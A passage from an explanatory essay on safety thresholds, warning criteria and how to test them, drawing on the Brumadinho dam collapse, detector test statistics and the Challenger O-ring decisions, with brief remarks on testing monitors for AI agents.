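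The panel attributed this to the tailings, which were rich in iron. Oxidation had probably bonded the grains together, making the material stiff but brittle, so it moved very little before it broke. The waterlogged tailings then lost most of their strength and flowed like a heavy liquid. The panel thought slow internal movement, together with heavy rain that had weakened the drier upper layers, had finally been enough to start the collapse.

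Others argue that the dam did give warning. Grebby, Sowter and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced analysis of satellite data reveals ground deformation precursors to the Brumadinho Tailings Dam collapse*, reanalysed free satellite radar images with a method that works on vegetated ground. It measured 99.5% of the dam, compared with 3.3% for a conventional method. At several points, the ground sank faster and faster in the last months before the collapse. Waste that is only settling sinks more slowly over time, so they took the acceleration as a sign of trouble.

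They then estimated when the dam would fail. As a slope approaches failure, $1/v$, the inverse of its speed, often falls in a roughly straight line, and the slope should fail when the line reaches zero. If a point moves at 1 mm a day and ten days later at 2 mm a day, $1/v$ has dropped from 1 to 0.5, and the line reaches zero on day 20. If the second speed is really 1.5 mm a day, the line reaches zero on day 30, so a small error in the measured speed can move the estimated date a long way.

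Grebby and colleagues conclude that an operator who required three overlapping forecasts before acting would have had about 40 days' notice. A blog post on the American Geophysical Union's site (AGU, 2021) cites the study as evidence that even dams that fail very quickly probably show detectable signs. It also cites research suggesting that even a short warning would have saved many lives.

This may be right, but the evidence is thin. The researchers knew the date of the collapse when they chose the points and the three-forecast rule. At one of those points, the forecast was correct 75 days ahead but became wrong when they added later images. They compared the dam with only one other, which was settling evenly, so they can't say how often the method would raise a false alarm across hundreds of dams. One of them also worked for Terra Motion, a company listed among the study's affiliations.

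The panel's conclusion also needs some caution. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* (2020), Vale commissioned the panel, and Brazil's mining regulator had said that Vale withheld information that could have prevented the disaster. The finding of "no precursor" also depends on which instruments were on the dam. There may have been a warning signal at Brumadinho that the dam lacked the instrument to detect.

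However, people could tell that the dam was dangerous without a precursor. The builders had raised it in stages, and when designers calculated its stability for the sixth raising, around 2000, the safety factors were lower than required. Calculations for the next raising used different assumptions and gave acceptable results, and the dam grew from about 60 metres to 86. Water had been seeping from its face since the 1980s. The dam was steep, badly drained and full of loose, wet material. Nobody could predict the day of a collapse from these facts, but they show that one was possible at any time.

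So the criterion should apply to the state of the dam, and the response should be to change the dam or move the people below it. The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020), published the year after the collapse, requires operators to deal with brittle failure through conservative design, "independent of trigger mechanisms". Designers have to allow for the possibility that something will set off a collapse, even if they can show that an earthquake or a drilling rig is unlikely to. Under the standard, the operator may have to resettle people if nothing else reduces the danger enough.

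A simple calculation shows how far away people would have to be for an alarm to protect them. Suppose the mud travels at 15 metres per second, and it takes 8 minutes from the start of the collapse for a siren to sound and everyone to reach high ground. The mud covers

$$15\times 480=7{,}200\text{ metres}$$

in that time. In a building 1 kilometre below the dam, people have just over a minute. No threshold or sensor will change this, because the alarm can't start before the collapse does.

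Authorities can act without a precursor. Two weeks after the Brumadinho collapse, they evacuated the area around another dam of the same type, because movement in a mine pit 1.5 kilometres away might have affected it. The satellite study later found only ordinary settlement at that dam. This doesn't make the evacuation a mistake, because residents below a brittle dam could not count on a second, clearer warning.

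### Doubt and vagueness

In any of these cases, it helps to ask whether people who knew every fact would still disagree. If they wouldn't, the remedy is better measurement. Inspecting the kill line at Macondo could have shown whether it was blocked. Running the satellite method on several hundred intact dams would show how often it gives false alarms. A company can estimate a model's success rate more precisely by having it make more attempts.

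Two people can agree on every symptom and test score and still disagree about whether harm to someone's health was "serious" or whether a model's help was "meaningful", because those words have no exact boundary. Better sensors can't resolve this, so someone has to draw the line or have the authority to decide each case.

A stipulated line is always somewhat arbitrary. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths, so a disaster that kills exactly 50 people falls outside it, although nobody thinks one more death would change the nature of the disaster. A numerical line is useful because everyone can apply it, but it misses cases just below it, such as the breach with 10,000 victims. A caution line could catch many of these.

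When cases vary too much for a numerical threshold, it works better to name one person to judge them, with a deadline and a default outcome if they miss it. By industry practice, BP's site leader had the final say on the test at Macondo, but the investigators believe that the group decided together and that the wish for consensus probably obscured who was responsible for what. The judge should give reasons in writing, so that similar cases get the same answer, and should not be the person who most wants to continue. Companies that decide whether their own models have crossed the line don't meet this last condition.

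Many questions involve both measurement and choice. Measurement can show how many people a chatbot harms each week, but someone has to choose how many are too many, and more data won't settle that. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers will implicitly set their own baselines if harm categories, monitoring and tolerances don't come in the right order. The companies would then be choosing the acceptable number themselves, perhaps without noticing.

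## Checking that the criterion still works

A criterion that was sound when it was written can be useless a year later. The sensor may have failed without anyone noticing, or managers may have grown used to readings that would once have stopped work. Before relying on a criterion, someone has to check that the equipment and the people still respond when the line is crossed, and that the line still matches the one in the safety analysis.

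American reactor licences require the first check. Besides limits, they contain "surveillance requirements", which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as tests, calibrations and inspections that maintain the necessary quality of equipment and keep operation within limits.

### Four kinds of test

In a surveillance test, a technician might apply a known pressure to a sensor and check that the alarm sounds at the setpoint. This test detects dead instruments and drift, but it can't show that the instrument measures the right thing. The lamp at Three Mile Island would have passed such a test because it responded to the command it was wired to.

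Some crossings are too dangerous to produce deliberately. Engineers can instead inject a false reading into the electronics behind the sensor and see whether the alarm sounds and the valve moves. To test a monitor for AI agents, they can run a harmless script that contacts an unlisted address or uses a decoy password. An injected signal tests only what comes after the point where it enters, so it won't reveal a blocked pipe in front of a pressure sensor.

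A drill also tests the people who respond. Someone triggers an alert without warning, preferably at an awkward hour, and times the response until the system has stopped. A drill that ends when a reviewer says "I would pause it now" won't show whether the reviewer has permission to pause it. Drills reveal slow handovers and wrong phone numbers, but they can't reproduce people's reluctance to stop a system when stopping is expensive. For example, pilots seem to abandon landings far more readily in a simulator than on airline flights.

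In a replay, engineers run the records of a past incident through the current monitor. The records contain real noise and a real crossing, and repeating the replay after every software update shows whether the monitor can still detect what it used to. But a replay tests only known crossings, and designers have often studied the same incident to improve the monitor, as OpenAI had before it replayed the Hugging Face breach. Keeping a few incidents hidden from the designers makes the result more convincing.

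### What 59 detections out of 59 prove

The calculation that limits how often a model could succeed after failing every test also limits how often a detector could miss after passing every test. If a detector misses 5% of crossings and the tests are independent, its chance of catching 59 out of 59 is

$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.048.$$

A detector that misses at least 5% of crossings would get a perfect score on 59 tests less than 5% of the time. If a detector does get a perfect score, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. A perfect score on 58 tests would fall just short. If the detector misses one crossing, they need 93 tests in total, with no other misses, to make the same claim. Adjusting the detector and repeating only the failed test isn't enough, because the adjusted detector hasn't been tested on the other 58.

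The claim also depends on the tests resembling real crossings. If all 59 tests are sudden jumps, but a fifth of real crossings are slow drifts that the detector can't pick up, it will miss at least 20% of real crossings even though it passed every test. Running one recording 59 times through a deterministic program counts as a single test. Engineers have to count false alarms separately, because an alarm that is always on would detect all 59 crossings.

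### How long a failed detector goes unnoticed

A detector that worked in every test can fail the next day. Suppose it fails unnoticed at a rate $\lambda$ of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every $T$ years. A failure falls, on average, halfway between two tests, so the share of time the detector is out of action is about

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}=\frac{0.02\times 1}{2}=1\%$$

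with yearly tests, and $0.02\times0.25/2=0.25\%$ with quarterly ones. That reduces the average from about 88 hours a year to 22. The averages hide an uneven pattern, since in most years a given detector doesn't fail at all, and when it does fail, yearly testing leaves it dead for about six months.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses this formula for safety equipment that rarely has to act. It assumes that repairs are quick and that real emergencies are much rarer than tests. Otherwise, an emergency may be the first sign that the equipment has failed.

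The formula also assumes that a test finds every failure. HSE gives an invented example of a shut-off valve that fails at a rate of 0.016 a year and gets a full test only every four years, which leaves it out of action 3.2% of the time. Technicians can move the valve part of the way every three months, but this finds only the failures that make up 0.009 of the 0.016. The result is

$$\frac{0.009\times0.25}{2}+\frac{0.007\times4}{2}\approx1.5\%.$$

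Even if they ran the partial test every hour, the figure would stay at 1.4%, because the other failures would remain hidden until the full test.

Frequent testing also takes the detector out of service. If each test lasts two hours, weekly tests keep it offline for 104 hours a year, or 1.2% of the time, which is slightly worse than testing it once a year.

### A leak test that helped cause the damage

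Crews assembled the Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters from steel segments at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint between segments, called a "field joint", and putty shielded the rings from hot gas. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks.

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, 1986), the air pushed the primary ring the wrong way, so at ignition the ring had to move across its groove before it could seal. At 100 pounds per square inch (psi), the putty could hold the air back by itself and hide a ring that didn't seal. NASA therefore raised the pressure to 200 psi, which reliably blew through the putty but left holes that let jets of hot gas reach the ring.

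In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with O-ring problems rose from 12% to 56% when the test pressure went from 50 to 100 psi, and to 88% at 200 psi. NASA had also switched to a new putty shortly before the first increase, so the pressure may not explain all the early rise. But the putty did not change before the second increase, and the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, agreed that the test was one cause of the holes. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, kept the higher pressure to be sure the joints passed.

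### How damage to the O-rings became acceptable

On 28 January 1986, a field joint on the right booster failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch. All seven people on board died.

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all, so any erosion crossed the safety boundary by their original standard. The table gives erosion depths in thousandths of an inch.

| Flight | What inspectors found | How managers treated it |
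|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | A primary ring in a field joint eroded by 53 | They left it out of the next flight's readiness review and the problem-tracking system |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | They accepted it, because the calculated maximum was 90 and a ring with 95 missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Hot gas past the primary ring in two field joints, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | Thiokol called it "not desirable but is acceptable" |
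| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 171 without ever sealing, and the secondary ring eroded by 32 | Mulloy imposed a constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The standard changed from no erosion to erosion within a calculated maximum, and the margin above that maximum was only about 5%. The erosion on flight 51-B was then 171, more than twice the latest prediction of 70. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints as well. He replied that the ring had never been able to seal, and that the weaker leak test had not revealed this. His explanation was plausible, but it allowed NASA to keep using a model that had just failed badly.

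The safe landings were weak evidence. Before Challenger, seven flights had come back with heat damage in their field joints. If such flights all carry the same risk, seven safe returns are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of disaster as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/7}\approx35\%.$$

Even the full record of 24 flights without a loss allows a risk of up to 12% per flight.

The tracking system also failed. In December 1985, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wanted to close problem records open for more than six months. Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring records, although nobody had fixed the joints. When asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January, five days before the launch, staff marked the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was an error and the reason the constraint did not come up in Challenger's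 readiness review. The dates don't fit his explanation well, because the main review took place on 15 January, when the record showed only that Thiokol's request had arrived.

Closing a record before anyone has fixed the problem is much like bypassing an alarm for a repair and forgetting to reconnect it, because people take the silence that follows to mean nothing is wrong. A bypass should therefore have an expiry date, after which the alarm comes back on or the system stops.

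### What the launch rules left out

NASA's launch commit criteria listed the conditions for a launch. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that they set a minimum air temperature of 31°F (about −1°C). They had no minimum for the joints. The air was at 36°F when Challenger launched, which met the criterion, but the calculated joint temperature was 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. That morning, a member of the ice inspection team had measured about 8°F on the surface of the right booster. According to the Commission, the team did not report the reading because no criterion covered surface temperatures.

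Another rule was based on the temperature of the wrong part of the rocket. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified only between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy answered that the 40 degrees applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55. McDonald objected that so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees in several hours of extreme cold. Its temperature was therefore a very poor guide to the temperature of a thin rubber seal near the surface.

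Thiokol already had evidence about cold seals. In 1985 bench tests, it moved metal plates apart to imitate an opening joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The engineer Roger Boisjoly recalls in the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect* that managers thought the results too sensitive to release. Thiokol did send them to Marshall that August, but nobody turned them into a launch rule.

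The flight record supported the same conclusion. The evening before the launch, managers looked only at flights with damaged joints, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. But when the undamaged flights are included, all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had heat damage, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

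That figure overstates the case somewhat, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the pressure of the leak test on field joints. Among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, all 4 cold ones had damage, compared with 2 of the 11 warm ones. This would happen by chance about once in 90 times, so the leak test alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints reached 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Mulloy objected that they were inventing a launch criterion on the eve of a launch. He had a point, since limits written overnight are often poor, and hot gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. But the lack of a criterion wasn't evidence that launching at 31°F was safe. The ban on changing limits during operation is meant to keep people from loosening them under pressure, and it shouldn't prevent anyone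 from stopping for a reason the limits don't cover.

Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after a private discussion. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, later said that they had tried and failed to prove that the motor wouldn't work. Normally they had to show that it was ready to fly.

### A gamble or a habit?

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Each time a shuttle returned safely with eroded rings, people treated the next flight as less risky and lowered their standards a little.

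In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a less deliberate process, in which people gradually came to see damage as normal. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst signs came in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, and eventually erosion was so common that people considered it normal. Reviews didn't break this pattern because senior officials relied on analyses from the project groups that had already accepted the damage. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", since the organisation can hide a danger even when nobody is trying to.

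The two accounts suggest different remedies. If managers were gambling, NASA needed different managers, and it did transfer or retire those responsible. But in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after years of accepting damage from falling foam. That loss supports Vaughan's explanation, but it isn't independent evidence, because she worked on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia and the board used her analysis of Challenger.

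Vaughan also explains how the drift Rasmussen described in general terms can get through a formal review. At each review, reviewers asked whether the latest damage was within previous experience, which included all the damage accepted at earlier reviews. Reviewers should compare every exceedance with the original limit as well as with the last flight, and should not accept a safe outcome as the reason for continuing. An exceedance that ends safely is useful mainly for finding out why nobody stopped at the limit.

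### When changing a limit is legitimate

NASA had made one sound revision to its classification of the same joint. Until 1982, it had classified the O-rings as redundant, meaning that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed. Tests in May of that year showed that the joint bent open as pressure rose, and Marshall's managers accepted that they could no longer rely on the secondary ring above about 40% of the maximum expected pressure. On 17 December, they reclassified the joint as a single point of failure that could destroy the shuttle. They based the change on test results and recorded their reasons before the next launch.

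Reclassifying the joint as non-redundant changed little in practice. The shuttle programme required redundancy in such systems, but on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch, a NASA official, Michael Weeks, signed a waiver of that requirement. He later said he had relied on a 1980 review, which predated the tests that prompted the reclassification. Two other officials said the waiver was approved so that the flight could go ahead, which Weeks denied. Long afterwards, some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still described the joint as redundant.

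The reclassification followed new evidence about the hazard. The waiver rested on older evidence, and without the waiver the programme's own rules would have prevented the flight. Loosening a limit can also be legitimate. In the earlier pressure vessel example, engineers can raise the setpoint by 1 bar if the protective system acts in 2 seconds instead of 4, and they can show this by repeating the original calculation with the new response time. If they raise it by 1 bar because the alarm keeps interrupting production, the calculation no longer supports the setpoint.

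A change to a limit therefore needs new evidence about the hazard, the instruments or the response. Someone who doesn't benefit from continued operation should check that evidence before the old limit ends. For an American reactor, the reviewer can compare the change with the plant's safety analysis. Safety staff should also take part in the review. The Presidential Commission found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before Challenger's launch.

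### A short audit

An auditor can check most of this without relying on anyone's assurances. They can choose a few alerts at random and trace each one from the first reading to the final decision. A missing record is also a bad result. For example, the Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident found no mention of the July 1985 launch constraint, or of its waivers, in any readiness briefing.

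| Question | Record to check | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| How many alerts were there, and how many were real? | Alert log and the review of each alert | No alerts and no recent test, or alerts that nobody classified |
| How long did it take to alert someone and then stop the system? | Times from real events and unannounced drills | A total longer than the margin allows |
| How often did someone continue past the line? | Overrides and waivers, with names and reasons | Repeated approvals by one person, or "no harm last time" as the reason |
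| Which alarms are bypassed now? | Bypass list, compared with the equipment | No expiry date, or a bypass missing from the list |
| How has the threshold changed since the start? | Every past value, with the evidence for each change | Evidence dated after the change, or a change made while people were waiting to continue |
| What did the last full test leave out? | Test procedure and results | A sensor, a kind of crossing or a response that no test has covered |
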